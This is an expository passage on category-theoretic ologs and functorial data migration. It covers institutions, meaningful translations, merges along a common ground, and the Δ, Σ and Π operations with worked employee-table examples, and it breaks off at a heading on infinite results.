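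Goguen and Burstall, in *Institutions* (1992), define an institution as a collection of vocabularies, maps between them, sentences and models for each vocabulary, and a relation specifying which models satisfy which sentences. A map between vocabularies carries sentences forwards and models backwards. The main requirement is the equivalence above, with sentences in place of path equations and models in place of data. Their slogan for it is "Truth is invariant under change of notation". This can be hard to prove for some logics, but it is easy for basic ologs because their only sentences are path equations. Goguen (2006), in a web page also called *Institutions*, lists databases and ontologies among the theory's applications.

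The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the requirement with propositional logic. Suppose an old vocabulary has two propositions, a and b, a new one has only c, and the map sends both a and b to c. The old sentence "b and not a" becomes "c and not c". Each model of the new vocabulary makes c either true or false, and reading that model in the old vocabulary gives a and b the same value as c. The old sentence and its translation are therefore both false in every such model.

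This example also shows why conclusions do not always carry back. Goguen and Burstall prove that if some sentences imply another, their translations imply its translation, but they note that the converse can fail. It can fail when a translation merges concepts. Nothing in the old vocabulary implies that a and b are equivalent, but both translate to c, so the claim becomes that c is equivalent to itself, which is trivially true.

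### Structure without meaning

The same trick can rescue the failed map from landlines to mobile phones. Instead of sending "is in" to its namesake, someone could send it to the three-step path through the phone number. The ambulance service's fact would then become

```
has . starts with . covers  =  has . starts with . covers
```

This holds trivially, so the new map is a valid translation. But the map replaces a phone's location with the region of its area code, so phone M2 is in Boston under this translation. An ambulance would go to the wrong city, even though every fact holds.

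Wu (2019), in *Gene ologs*, gives the example of TOR signaling and cAMP-mediated signaling, two Gene Ontology processes that are both kinds of signal transduction inside cells. Suppose one olog contains TOR signaling and another contains cAMP-mediated signaling, with the same more general types above them. Sending TOR signaling to cAMP-mediated signaling and leaving the other types alone gives a functor. Wu regards this functor as a structural analogy. The two processes occupy the same position in their ologs, but a TOR signaling event is not a cAMP-mediated signaling event.

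Spivak and Kent call a translation meaningful if it avoids this problem. Roughly, every intended instance of a type X in the old olog must also count as an instance of F(X) for the new olog's author, and the translation must respect the meaning of aspects in a similar way. They also give a precise version. Let I be the data on the old olog and J the data on the new one. Then F is meaningful relative to I and J if someone can exhibit a natural transformation

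```
I  =>  J seen through F
```

This assigns each old row to a row of the corresponding new type, in a way that respects every aspect.

The precise version is weaker than the rough one, because it can count a misleading translation as meaningful. One example is the translation that reads a mobile phone's location off its area code. Suppose the ambulance service has one landline on record, with a Boston number, and the mobile operator has the two phones above. We can send the landline to M1, the landline's number to M1's number, and the area code and region to themselves. These assignments respect every aspect, so they form a natural transformation and the translation counts as meaningful, even though the landline is not M1 or any other mobile phone.

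Fixing some of the assignments in advance tightens the definition. If each phone number must go to itself, then the landline has to go to a mobile phone with the same number. There is no such phone, so no suitable natural transformation exists. This helps only if the two sides already agree about phone numbers. The definition also depends on which rows people have recorded. If the old tables are empty, there is nothing to assign, so every translation satisfies the definition.

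Pérez and Spivak object that this definition, like the early definition of an instance, ignores the labels. They illustrate the problem with two ologs that have one type each, "a human" and "a person". The first olog's table lists Emmy Noether and George W. Bush, and the second's lists five people, including these two and their fathers. There are no aspects to respect, so a natural transformation can send each of the two humans to any of the five people. That gives 5² = 25 natural transformations, only one of which sends each human to the same person.

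Pérez and Spivak solve this by adding a phrase for each type that states how its instances relate to their counterparts. If the phrase is "is", then Emmy Noether must go to herself and George W. Bush to himself. If it is "has as father", then she must go to Max Noether and he to George H. W. Bush. Either phrase picks out one of the 25 assignments. The people who wrote the ologs have to endorse each phrase as a function and each pair of rows as an example of its phrase. Pérez and Spivak call a functor with suitable phrases a linguistic functor.

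These phrases must fit together with the aspects. In another of their examples, the old olog gives the father and mother of "a legitimate child", an old-fashioned term for a child born within a marriage. The new olog gives the man and woman in a marriage. The phrase "was born in" links the child to the marriage, and "is" links the father to a man and the mother to a woman. We can get from a child to a man through the child's father or through the marriage in which the child was born. Anyone who endorses the translation has to agree that both routes lead to the same man.

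Not every functor has phrases that fit. Pérez and Spivak consider an olog in which a man is an object. One functor sends "a man" to "an animal" and "an object" to the animal's weight. The phrases "is" and "has as weight" fit this functor, because a man weighs the same whether we regard him as an animal or as an object. Another functor sends "a man" to "a woman" and "an object" to a number between 20 and 120 that the olog assigns to each woman. The first phrase is easy to find, because a man has a woman as his mother. But the second phrase would have to apply to any object and, when that object is a man, give the number assigned to his mother. Pérez and Spivak think it very unlikely that anyone would endorse such a phrase.

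They also question the direction of the assignment. When one olog is a small part of another, more people probably understand the small one, so it may have more data. It then makes more sense to assign each row of the larger olog's data to a row of the smaller one's. Wu counts the inclusion of a small olog in a larger one as meaningful. This holds for the instances the ologs' authors intend, but it need not hold for the rows each of them has written down.

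### Common ground

Spivak and Kent write that there is "little hope" that one person's world-view completely contains another's, even after renaming. They therefore see little chance of finding a meaningful translation directly from one person's olog to the other's. A translation needs a counterpart for every type and a matching fact for every fact, so a single concept or belief that the other person doesn't share rules it out.

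Instead, they suggest that the two people look for a common ground, which is a third olog with a meaningful translation into each of theirs:

```
first person's olog  <--  common ground  -->  second person's olog
```

Category theorists call this shape a span. The common ground needs to contain only what both people accept. It can range from an empty olog, which leaves the two ologs with no connection, to one that is the same as both of them.

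A common ground can also grow. One person explains a new type, aspect or fact in terms of what the two already share, and the other may recognise it as something already in their own olog, add it, or reject it. Larger groups can have a common ground for each pair and another for the whole group, with translations from the group's common ground into each pair's. Spivak and Kent suggest that companies that do business together could write their common ground into a legal contract.

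Once two people have a common ground, they can merge their ologs. The merged olog contains every type and aspect from both, except that two items become one if they come from the same item in the common ground. It also contains the translated facts from both. The merged olog is a pushout, the same construction that combined the cells of an arm and a torso, but with ologs instead of sets of cells. For larger groups, it is a colimit. Goguen and Burstall prove that whenever vocabularies can be glued together in this way, the theories written in them can be too.

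In Wu's example, the common ground consists of the general types that both ologs share. The merged olog has TOR signaling and cAMP-mediated signaling as two separate processes under those types. Wu warns against gluing the ologs along the misleading functor because that would merge the two processes into one.

Finally, each person gets back the consequences of the merged olog that can be stated in their own vocabulary. These are the equations whose translations hold in the merged olog. The two sets of facts can interact there, so people may learn things they could not have worked out alone. If the common ground is empty, the facts do not interact, and each person gets back only what already followed from their own facts.

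### A small merge

Suppose a company's personnel office and its building office keep separate ologs. The personnel office has the rule about managers from Spivak's employee database:

```
an employee  -- has as manager  -->  an employee
an employee  -- works in        -->  a department

Fact:  has as manager . works in  =  works in
```

The building office also records managers and departments, but it has no facts about managers. Its own fact is that people sit on their department's floor:

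```
an employee   -- has as manager  -->  an employee
an employee   -- works in        -->  a department
a department  -- occupies        -->  a floor
an employee   -- sits on         -->  a floor

Fact:  works in . occupies  =  sits on
```

The common ground has the types "an employee" and "a department", the aspects "has as manager" and "works in", and no facts. The merged olog has three types, four aspects and both facts. In it, someone can work out where an employee's manager sits:

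```
has as manager . sits on
    =  has as manager . works in . occupies    (building office's fact)
    =  works in . occupies                     (personnel office's fact)
    =  sits on                                 (building office's fact)
```

Everyone therefore sits on the same floor as their manager. Neither office could have derived this alone. The building office's own fact allows a manager to work in another department on another floor, and the personnel office can't state the conclusion because its olog has no floors. The equation uses only the building office's vocabulary, so it goes back to the building office as a new conclusion, along with the personnel office's rule, while the personnel office learns nothing new.

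The result depends on what the common ground contains. If the two offices had left "has as manager" out of the common ground, the merged olog would have two separate aspects with that label. It would still imply that people sit on the same floor as the manager the personnel office lists for them, but it would imply nothing about the manager the building office lists. The building office also could not state the conclusion in its own vocabulary.

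Including an aspect that the two offices understand differently is worse. Suppose the building office uses "manager" to mean the head of an employee's current project, who may come from another department. The derivation is still valid, but the building office would now conclude that project heads always sit with their teams, which may be false. It could discover the mistake by checking its seating records, but a failed check would not show whether the match or one of the two facts was wrong.

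A merge of basic ologs never produces a contradiction because, as Spivak and Kent point out, some data satisfies every possible fact. If every type has the same set of rows and every aspect sends each row to itself, then all paths agree. A conflict can instead appear as an unwanted equation. Suppose one office declares that anyone who manages other people is their own manager, so following "has as manager" twice gives the same result as following it once. Another office uses the same phrase for a scheme in which employees look after each other in pairs, so following it twice leads back to the original employee. If the offices treat the two aspects as the same, then all employees are their own managers. This is consistent, so a program that checks only for contradictions will not detect the problem, and people who know the company have to notice that the conclusion is absurd.

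## Moving data along a translation

A translation F from C to D determines three ways of moving data between the two schemas. One moves data backwards, from D to C, and the other two move it forwards, from C to D.

| Operation | Symbol | Moves data | Rough effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullback | Δ | from D to C | copies, splits or drops tables and columns |
| Left pushforward | Σ | from C to D | takes unions, glues rows and adds placeholders |
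| Right pushforward | Π | from C to D | joins tables and keeps only what matches |

Fong and Spivak offer a mnemonic for the Greek letters: Δ duplicates or destroys, Σ sums, and Π takes products.

Spivak explains all three with one example. Schema C has a table T1 with people's Social Security numbers (SSNs) and names, and a table T2 with names and salaries. Schema D has a single table T with SSNs, names and salaries.

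```
C:   T1 -->  SSN, First, Last
     T2 -->       First, Last, Salary

D:   T  -->  SSN, First, Last, Salary
```

SSN, First, Last and Salary are also tables, but each only lists allowed values: five SSNs, six first names, five last names and five salaries. Some of these values are not used in any row. Neither schema has any facts. F sends T1 and T2 to T, and everything else to the item with the same name.

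### Pullback

Suppose D holds the following data, J.

| T | SSN | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 115-234 | Bob | Smith | $250 |
| p2 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith | $300 |
| p3 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones | $100 |

To build the pullback Δ_F(J), we take each table of C, find the table of D that F sends it to, and copy that table's rows from J. F sends both T1 and T2 to T, so each gets T's three rows but keeps only the columns it has in C.

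| T1 | SSN | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 115-234 | Bob | Smith |
| p2 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith |
| p3 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones |

| T2 | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Bob | Smith | $250 |
| p2 | Sue | Smith | $300 |
| p3 | Alice | Jones | $100 |

Database users call these two tables projections of T. The row labels match here only because we copied them; Spivak's paper uses different labels in the two tables. Row labels carry no meaning in this model, so only the names connect Bob's SSN with his salary.

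Δ_F(J) is the composite of F, which goes from C to D, and J, which goes from D to sets. This composite is a functor from C to sets, which is an instance of C. Δ_F therefore takes instances of D to instances of C, opposite to the direction of F. Spivak's textbook has a slogan for this: "If I get my information from you, then your information becomes my information."

In the airline example, Δ copies every seat from the single table into both the economy table and the first-class table, which is a poor way to recover the cabins. Fong and Spivak also use Δ to draw a machine as a graph. The machine's schema has one table of states, with a column for the next state. The graph's schema has a table of vertices and a table of arrows, with columns for each arrow's source and target. Their translation sends both of the graph's tables to the table of states, "source" to the trivial path, and "target"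 to the next-state column. For a machine with seven states, Δ gives a graph with seven vertices and seven arrows, one from each state to the state that follows it.

Papers on functorial data migration differ on the direction of a "schema mapping". The dictionary of database and category terms in Spivak's paper equates a schema mapping from C to D with a functor from D to C, following the direction in which Δ moves data. By that convention, F in the running example would be a schema mapping from D to C. But *Algebraic Data Integration* (Schultz and Wisnesky, 2015) uses "schema mapping" for the functor itself, in the functor's own direction. A reader who takes a definition from one paper and a mapping from the other could apply Δ where they need Σ or Π.

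### Right pushforward

For the forward operations, suppose C holds the following data, I, in which the two tables list partly different people.

| T1 | SSN | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 115-234 | Bob | Smith |
| a2 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith |
| a3 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones |

| T2 | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | Alice | Jones | $100 |
| b2 | Sam | Miller | $150 |
| b3 | Sue | Smith | $300 |
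| b4 | Carl | Pratt | $200 |

The right pushforward Π_F(I) fills T with the pairs of rows, one from T1 and one from T2, that agree on both first and last name. Of the 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs, two match. Bob Smith and Sue Smith, for example, don't match because they agree only on last name.

| T | SSN | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 with b3 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith | $300 |
| a3 with b1 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones | $100 |

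Every row of the result is complete, but Bob, Sam and Carl have disappeared from it. Database users know this operation as a join.

Π pairs rows that agree on every column the tables share. In the airline example, it would pair economy seats with first-class seats that have the same price and position, and an airline should have no such pairs. Fong and Spivak point out that the operation becomes useful with other labels. If the two tables list first-class seats and seats in a rewards programme, Π finds the seats in both. If the tables share no columns, every pair matches. In Schultz and Wisnesky's example, Π combines a table of three names and salaries with a separate table of three ages into nine rows, so Alice appears with each age.

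### Left pushforward

The left pushforward Σ_F(I) puts every row of T1 and every row of T2 into T, which gives 3 + 4 = 7 rows.

| T | SSN | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 115-234 | Bob | Smith | a1.Salary |
| a2 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith | a2.Salary |
| a3 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones | a3.Salary |
| b1 | b1.SSN | Alice | Jones | $100 |
| b2 | b2.SSN | Sam | Miller | $150 |
| b3 | b3.SSN | Sue | Smith | $300 |
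| b4 | b4.SSN | Carl | Pratt | $200 |

T1 has no salaries and T2 has no SSNs, but T must have an entry in every column, so Σ creates a placeholder for each missing entry. For example, "a1.Salary" stands for Bob's unknown salary. Logicians call such symbols Skolem variables, and database theorists call them labelled nulls. Someone who learns Bob's salary can set the placeholder equal to it. Someone who learns only that two people earn the same amount can set their two placeholders equal to each other.

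The placeholders also join the lists of values. The list of salaries grows from five entries to eight, and the list of SSNs from five to nine.

Sue and Alice now each appear twice, once with an SSN and once with a salary. Neither C nor F contains anything that equates the Sue Smith in T1 with the Sue Smith in T2, so Σ keeps them as separate rows.

Σ can create whole rows as well as single entries. Spivak's textbook has a schema in which every child has a mother, every mother has a first child, and the mother of a mother's first child is that same mother. Suppose the old schema has only a table of children, containing Amy. Σ adds a placeholder for Amy's mother and another for her mother's first child, so the new data has two children and one mother. The placeholder child may be Amy herself, but we can't tell from the old data.

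### Recording which rows are the same person

To avoid the duplicates, someone has to specify which rows of T1 and T2 describe the same person. One way is to add a third table to C, with one column pointing to T1, one pointing to T2, and a row for each matching pair.

| Overlap | row in T1 | row in T2 |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | a2 | b3 |
| O2 | a3 | b1 |

The extended translation sends Overlap to T and both of its columns to the trivial path on T. A trivial path leads from each row back to itself, so O1, a2 and b3 must all become the same row of T. Σ therefore merges the two Sues, and likewise the two Alices.

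| T | SSN | First | Last | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 115-234 | Bob | Smith | a1.Salary |
| a2 = b3 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith | $300 |
| a3 = b1 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones | $100 |
| b2 | b2.SSN | Sam | Miller | $150 |
| b4 | b4.SSN | Carl | Pratt | $200 |

The result has 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 rows, one for each distinct person, and four of the seven placeholders are gone. Sue's SSN comes from T1 and her salary from T2.

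This identification was extra information. The original translation specifies that T1 and T2 list the same kind of thing as T, but not which of their rows list the same individual. Whoever fills in Overlap has to know the people or guess from their names, which can mislead because a company may well employ two people named Sue Smith. The entries also affect Π, which now gives one row for each overlap entry whose two names agree, so the count is still two. Deleting O2 would leave Π with one row and Σ with six.

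Schultz and Wisnesky face the same problem when they combine two databases of medical patients. They enter the overlap by hand, though they note that record-matching software could propose it. One patient is Peter in one database and Pete in the other, so they leave patients' names out of what the databases share. Otherwise, gluing his two records would also glue the names, and the combined database would contain the equation "Pete" = "Peter". The Overlap example has this risk because T1 and T2 use the same list of first names. If T2 listed Alice as "Ali", gluing her two rows would turn "Ali" and "Alice" into a single first name for everyone in the database.

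A direct link between the tables can replace the overlap table when every row has a partner. In *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration*, Spivak and Wisnesky (2015) take the three names with salaries and the three ages, and add a column that points from each name to an age. Σ and Π then give the same three complete rows, because the column pairs the rows off exactly. If Alice's and Bob's rows pointed to the same age row instead, Π would still give three rows, but Σ would merge Alice's and Bob's rows into one, because it makes each name the same row of the new table as the age it points to.

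### Calculating one table at a time

The results above come from two general formulas, which give the rows of any table d in D.

```
Σ_F(I)(d)  =  colimit of I(c)  over all pairs (c, g)
              where g is an arrow from F(c) to d

Π_F(I)(d)  =  limit of I(c)    over all pairs (c, g)
              where g is an arrow from d to F(c)
```

Here c is a table of C, and g can be any path in D, including a trivial one. If D's facts make two paths equal, they count as one arrow.

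We compute the colimit in two steps. First, we make a separate copy of the rows I(c) for every pair (c, g). Then, whenever C has an arrow h from c to c′ such that F(h) followed by g′ equals g, we glue each row x in the copy for (c, g) to the row that h gives for x in the copy for (c′, g′).

The only arrow into T is its trivial path, and F sends T1 and T2 to T, so the pairs for T are T1 and T2, each with the trivial path. C has no arrow between T1 and T2, so no rows are glued and T has 3 + 4 = 7 rows. Including the Overlap table adds a third pair with two rows, making nine. Each overlap row is glued to one row of T1 and one row of T2, and these four gluings reduce the total to five.

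The placeholders come from the same formula. The arrows into Salary in D are its trivial path and the salary column of T. The pairs are Salary with the trivial path, and T1 and T2 with the salary column, which gives 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 entries. C has an arrow from T2 to Salary, which glues each row of T2 to its salary and leaves eight entries. C has no arrow from T1 to Salary, so the three rows of T1 remain as separate entries in the list of salaries. The placeholder a1.Salary is Bob's row, listed a second time as a salary. The Overlap table removes Sue's placeholder because her row in T1 is then glued, through O1, to her row in T2 and so to $300.

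The rows of the limit are the compatible ways to choose one row of I(c) for every pair (c, g). Compatible means that if C has an arrow h from c to c′, and g followed by F(h) equals g′, then h takes the row chosen for (c, g) to the row chosen for (c′, g′).

Five arrows lead out of T, which are its trivial path and its four columns. The pairs are T1 and T2 with the trivial path, and each of the four lists with its column. We therefore have to choose a row t1 of T1, a row t2 of T2, an SSN, a first name, a last name and a salary:

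```
SSN     =  SSN of t1
First   =  First of t1  =  First of t2
Last    =  Last of t1   =  Last of t2
Salary  =  Salary of t2
```

The rows t1 and t2 determine everything else, and the two middle lines rule out ten of the twelve pairs. The only arrow out of Salary is its trivial path, so Π copies the list of salaries without creating placeholders.

Fong and Spivak apply both operations to an extreme case, in which D has one table and no columns. C has a table of emails, with columns for the sender and the receiver, and a table of addresses. In the six emails, Bob writes to Grace, Emmy and himself, Grace writes to Pat, and Sue and Doug write to each other. Σ merges each email with its sender and receiver, which leaves two entries, one for Bob's group of four correspondents and one for Sue and Doug. Π returns every pair of an email and an address in which the address is both the sender and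 the receiver. The only such pair is Bob's email to himself and his address, so Π gives one entry.

### What the adjunctions guarantee

The formulas look complicated, but Σ and Π are the only operations, up to renaming rows, that fit Δ in the following way. For any data I on C and J on D:

```
maps from Σ_F(I) to J   correspond one-to-one with   maps from I to Δ_F(J)
maps from J to Π_F(I)   correspond one-to-one with   maps from Δ_F(J) to I
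```

The maps are natural transformations, so they respect every column. Δ has a left adjoint, Σ, and a right adjoint, Π. *Categorical Data Structures for Technical Computing* (2021) recommends these correspondences as the simplest way to think about the adjunctions.

Suppose a new personnel file on D lists all five people with complete details. Bob earns $250, Sam's SSN is 118-334 and Carl's is 342-164. Sending each row of T1 and T2 to the right person gives a map from the old data to the pullback of the new file. By the first correspondence, this map corresponds to one from the seven-row table to the new file, which sends both of Sue's rows to Sue and the placeholder for Bob's salary to $250. In the same way, any map from the old data to the pullback of data on D corresponds to a choice of which rows to merge and what to replace the placeholders with, and the seven-row table leaves all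 of these choices open.

Spivak and Kent's test for a meaningful translation requires a map from I to the pullback of J along F. By the first correspondence, this is equivalent to requiring a map from Σ(I) to J.

Spivak and Wisnesky describe how all three operations also move maps between datasets. An insertion or merge in the original data therefore gives a map from the moved old version to the moved new version, while a deletion or split gives a map from new to old. However, an insertion in the original data can become a merge in the moved data.

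The company with employees and departments shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose it keeps its records in the schema without rules and uses Σ to move them to the schema with rules. Someone then hires Emmy Noether in Production and makes Turing, who works in Sales, her manager. Σ makes her record fit the rules by gluing:

1. Noether's department must be her manager's department, so Production and Sales become one department.
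2. A department has one secretary, so the secretaries of Sales and Production, Hilbert and Russell, become one person.
3. A person has one manager, so their managers, Turing and Russell, become one person.

The new data has one department and two employees. One is Noether, and the other is Hilbert, Russell and Turing merged into a single employee, with their last names merged too. Π resolves the same conflict by dropping Noether and leaving everyone else unchanged. The company wants the record corrected, and neither result does that.

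We can use the second correspondence to work out what happens when users edit a view, which is data computed from other data. Suppose the company stores J, the complete three-row table, and shows its users the pullback. Spivak notes that if a user inserts rows into the view, there is exactly one corresponding map from the stored data to Π of the edited view. If the user adds Noether to both T1 and T2, Π gives a table with a fourth row for her. If the user adds her only to T1, she has no match in T2, so the update is still well defined, but Π gives the same three rows as before, without Noether.

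The corresponding operation for deletions is Σ. If a user deletes Bob from both tables of the view, Σ gives four rows, two each for Sue and Alice, which map to the two people who remain. If the view also includes the Overlap table and the user deletes Bob's entry there too, Σ gives only two rows.

Σ is a left adjoint, so it preserves colimits, and an analyst gets the same result by combining datasets before or after moving them. Π is a right adjoint, so it preserves limits, but it doesn't generally preserve unions. Suppose one office holds only T1 and another holds only T2. If each office applies Π to its own data, both get an empty table T, because neither has anything to match. If they combine their data first, they get two rows.

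Spivak's textbook applies Σ to a problem much like that of an agent revising its world model. Scientists change how they think about a subject, but their old data stays in the old schemas. They can use Σ to move every old dataset into the current schema and then combine the results, provided there is a translation from each schema to the next. Schultz and Wisnesky note that applying Σ along two translations in turn agrees with applying it once along their composite, so passing through the intermediate schemas doesn't affect the result. The combined dataset will have many placeholders, and the scientists still have to decide what to do with them.

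### Round trips

Moving data and then moving it back often changes it. The adjunctions provide a map between the original data and the returned data, which shows what has changed. For example, the identity map on Σ_F(I) corresponds to a map from I to Δ_F(Σ_F(I)), the result of moving I forwards and then back. There are four such maps, one for each kind of round trip, and category theorists call them units and counits.

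| Start with | Apply | Rows after the round trip | Comparison map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rows in T | Δ, then Σ | 6 in T | returned data to original |
| 3 rows in T | Δ, then Π | 3 in T | original data to returned |
| 3 rows in T1, 4 in T2 | Σ, then Δ | 7 in T1, 7 in T2 | original data to returned |
| 3 rows in T1, 4 in T2 | Π, then Δ | 2 in T1, 2 in T2 | returned data to original |

The direction of the comparison map determines how to read it. If the map runs from the original data to the returned data, two original rows with the same image indicate loss, and a returned row that no original row maps to has been invented. If it runs from the returned data to the original data, an original row that no returned row maps to has been lost, and two returned rows with the same image are duplicates.

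Applying Δ and then Σ to the three-row table splits each person's row into two, one with the SSN and one with the salary, without rejoining them. The comparison map sends both rows to the right person and each placeholder to the true value. Defining this map requires the original data, so someone who has only the six rows can't use it to repair them.

Δ followed by Π returns the three-row table intact, but this depends on the data. Suppose we add a second Alice Jones, with SSN 342-164 and a salary of $200. Δ puts two Alice Joneses in T1 and two in T2, and Π matches them in all four combinations. Two of these are false rows that pair one Alice's SSN with the other's salary, so the returned table has six rows instead of the original four. The comparison map sends each original row to its correct counterpart, so the two false rows are outside its image.

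Applying Σ and then Δ to T1 and T2 keeps all the original data, but it adds four rows with placeholder SSNs to T1 and three rows with placeholder salaries to T2. Applying Π and then Δ instead adds no made-up values, but T1 loses Bob, and T2 loses Sam and Carl.

The Overlap table repairs the round trip only for data that starts on D. Δ records in Overlap which rows belong together, so either Σ or Π then returns the original data, even with two Alice Joneses. Data that starts in T1, T2 and Overlap still changes. Σ produces five rows, and Δ turns these into five rows in each of the three tables, so Bob gains a row in T2 with a placeholder for his salary.

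### When nothing is lost

Every round trip returns every dataset unchanged only if F is close to an equivalence of categories. An equivalence is a functor that meets two conditions. First, it matches the arrows from X to Y in C one-to-one with the arrows from F(X) to F(Y) in D, for every X and Y. Second, every object of D is isomorphic to F(c) for some c in C, which means that there are arrows in both directions that undo each other. The translation that sends T1 and T2 to T fails the first condition, because T has a trivial path to itself but C has no arrow from T1 to T2 to match it.

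Spivak's repair links the two tables with a column i12 from T1 to T2 and a column i21 from T2 to T1, both of which F sends to the trivial path on T. Two facts declare them mutually inverse:

```
i12 . i21  =  the trivial path on T1
i21 . i12  =  the trivial path on T2
```

The pullback of the original three-row table now includes the links.

| T1 | SSN | First | Last | i12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
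| p1 | 115-234 | Bob | Smith | q1 |
| p2 | 122-988 | Sue | Smith | q2 |
| p3 | 198-877 | Alice | Jones | q3 |

| T2 | First | Last | Salary | i21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | Bob | Smith | $250 | p1 |
| q2 | Sue | Smith | $300 | p2 |
| q3 | Alice | Jones | $100 | p3 |

Besides the two inverse rules, C must have facts requiring linked rows to have the same first name and the same last name. Without these facts, Bob's row in T1 could link to Alice's row in T2, and Σ would have to make "Bob" and "Alice" the same name. With them, F is an equivalence, so Σ and Π agree up to the labels on the rows, and both undo Δ.

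The repair also limits what C can hold. The rows of T1 and T2 must now correspond one to one, so the data with three people in one table and four in the other no longer fits. Bob can't be in T1 unless T2 has a row for him with a value in its salary column. The new C can hold the same data as D, so moving data between them changes nothing.

Spivak says that both round trips work only if F is an equivalence, which is slightly too strong. Consider a schema with a table of employees, a column Manager and the fact that every manager is their own manager, so Manager.Manager = Manager. Now add a table of bosses:

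```
an employee  -- reports to  -->  a boss
a boss       -- is          -->  an employee

Facts:  reports to . is  =  Manager
        is . reports to  =  the trivial path on a boss
```

In the company's original data, Hilbert and Turing report to Turing, and Russell reports to himself, so there are three employees and two bosses. The new table adds no information, because the bosses are the employees who are their own managers, and anyone can rebuild the table from the Manager column. But the translation from the smaller schema to the larger one is not an equivalence, because "a boss" is not isomorphic to "an employee". If it were, the two tables would always have the same number of rows.

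An arrow like Manager is an idempotent because following it twice gives the same result as following it once. It splits when the schema has a table like "a boss" through which it factors in this way, and "a boss" is then a retract of "an employee". *Morita homotopy theory for (∞,1)-categories and ∞-operads* (2017) restates the classical result that Σ and Δ undo each other exactly when F meets the first condition for an equivalence and every object of D is a retract of F(c) for some c. Equivalently, F becomes an equivalence once we add the missing tables for all idempotents in both schemas.

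*Toposes of Monoid Actions* (2021) gives the corresponding test for any two schemas: they have equivalent categories of data exactly when they become equivalent after this completion. *Cauchy density* (2025) proves a version for data with values in any category where idempotents split, as they do in the category of sets. The only idempotents in the schemas with T1, T2 and T are trivial paths, so Spivak's simpler condition is correct for those schemas.

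## Making migration work in real databases

In the basic theory, every value is a row in some table. In the examples above, "Bob" and "$250" were rows in lists of names and salaries, and they had no more meaning than row labels. Schultz and Wisnesky call this the attribute problem. Their example is a table of three people, Alice, Bob and Sue, with their ages and salaries. Under the theory, the table rightly counts as the same data if only the row numbers change, but it also wrongly counts as the same data if the names change to Amy, Bill and Susan.

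### Strings, numbers and unknown salaries

Spivak and Wisnesky separated attributes from ordinary columns. An attribute takes its values from a fixed set, such as the strings or the integers. A typed instance is an ordinary instance plus, for each attribute, a function from the rows to that attribute's set of values. A map between typed instances can still send a row to one with a different label, but it must preserve attributes, so Alice's row can only go to the row of someone called Alice. This definition requires every row to have an actual value for every attribute, so it doesn't allow a placeholder such as a1.Salary. The facts also can't mention attributes.

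Schultz and colleagues replaced the fixed sets with an algebraic theory, which lists data types, the operations on them and the equations those operations obey. For example, it might include numbers, addition and the equation 0 + x = x. A schema extends this theory with tables, columns and facts, and an instance extends the schema with rows and entries. Maps between schemas or instances must keep the theory of data types fixed, so they cannot change the value Alice to Amy.

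Facts can now use arithmetic. Suppose we add columns for bonuses and total pay to the combined employee table, with the fact that Pay = Salary + Bonus. Here are three rows of the new table.

| T | First | Salary | Bonus | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Bob | a1.Salary | 50 | a1.Salary + 50 |
| a2 = b3 | Sue | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| b2 | Sam | 150 | b2.Bonus | 150 + b2.Bonus |

Bob's pay is the expression a1.Salary + 50, where a1.Salary is his unknown salary. If someone later adds the equation a1.Salary = 250, his pay becomes $300. SQL databases usually record a missing salary as NULL, and NULL + 50 is NULL, so the result no longer shows that Bob's pay is $50 more than his salary.

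The equations in the theory determine what a program can work out about a placeholder. Suppose we know that Bob's pay is $300 but don't know his salary, so a1.Salary + 50 = 300. The program can derive a1.Salary = 250 if the theory includes subtraction and its usual laws, but not if the theory defines addition only by counting up from zero, because then no equation lets it cancel the 50. In an example with inequalities from Schultz and colleagues, Pablo earns between 65 and 75 and nobody earns more than their manager, so Pablo's manager earns at least 65.

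Σ can still make different values equal here. Suppose someone mistakenly adds an entry to the Overlap table that pairs Sue's row in T1 with Alice's row in T2. Sue and Alice then become one person with one salary, so their separate salaries give the equation 300 = 100. Because this equation is between numbers, it affects every row in the database. With subtraction, for example, it implies that 200 = 0. Schultz and Wisnesky note that Δ and Π never add such equations but Σ can. Their program has a simple test, which substitutes values for placeholders wherever an equation allows it and then looks for equations that the theory of data types doesn't already prove. No algorithm can classify every case correctly, so the test is conservative and rejects some harmless data.

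The algebraic account also limits what a schema can contain. A column must start from a single table, so "the common boss of two employees" can't be a column. Without this restriction, Π might not exist.

### Proving that two paths are equal

To check a translation, a program has to show that each declared fact becomes a true equation in the target schema. *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (Daimler and Wisnesky, 2019) points out that no algorithm can do this for every pair of schemas.

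A schema with one table and several columns that all lead back to it shows why. If we write each column as a letter, a path is a string of letters, and a fact lets us replace one string with another wherever it occurs. Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved in 1947 that no algorithm can decide, for every such set of replacements, whether two strings are equal. Roughly, a string can represent a computer's memory, and each fact can represent one step of its program. The starting string then equals a certain final string exactly when the computer eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will.

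A program can list all the consequences of the facts one by one. If two paths are equal, it will eventually find a proof, but if they aren't, it may search forever. Schultz and Wisnesky's software therefore uses a method called Knuth–Bendix completion, which tries to turn the equations into one-way rules that reduce every path to a simplest form. Two paths are then equal exactly when they have the same simplest form. The method works easily for the company with employees and departments:

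```
Manager.isIn    becomes  isIn
Secretary.isIn  becomes  the trivial path

Secretary.Manager.isIn  ->  Secretary.isIn  ->  the trivial path
```

Neither rule applies to Secretary.Manager or to Secretary, so these are different paths, and a secretary doesn't have to be their own manager. For some other schemas, completion never finishes.

### Infinite results and the chase

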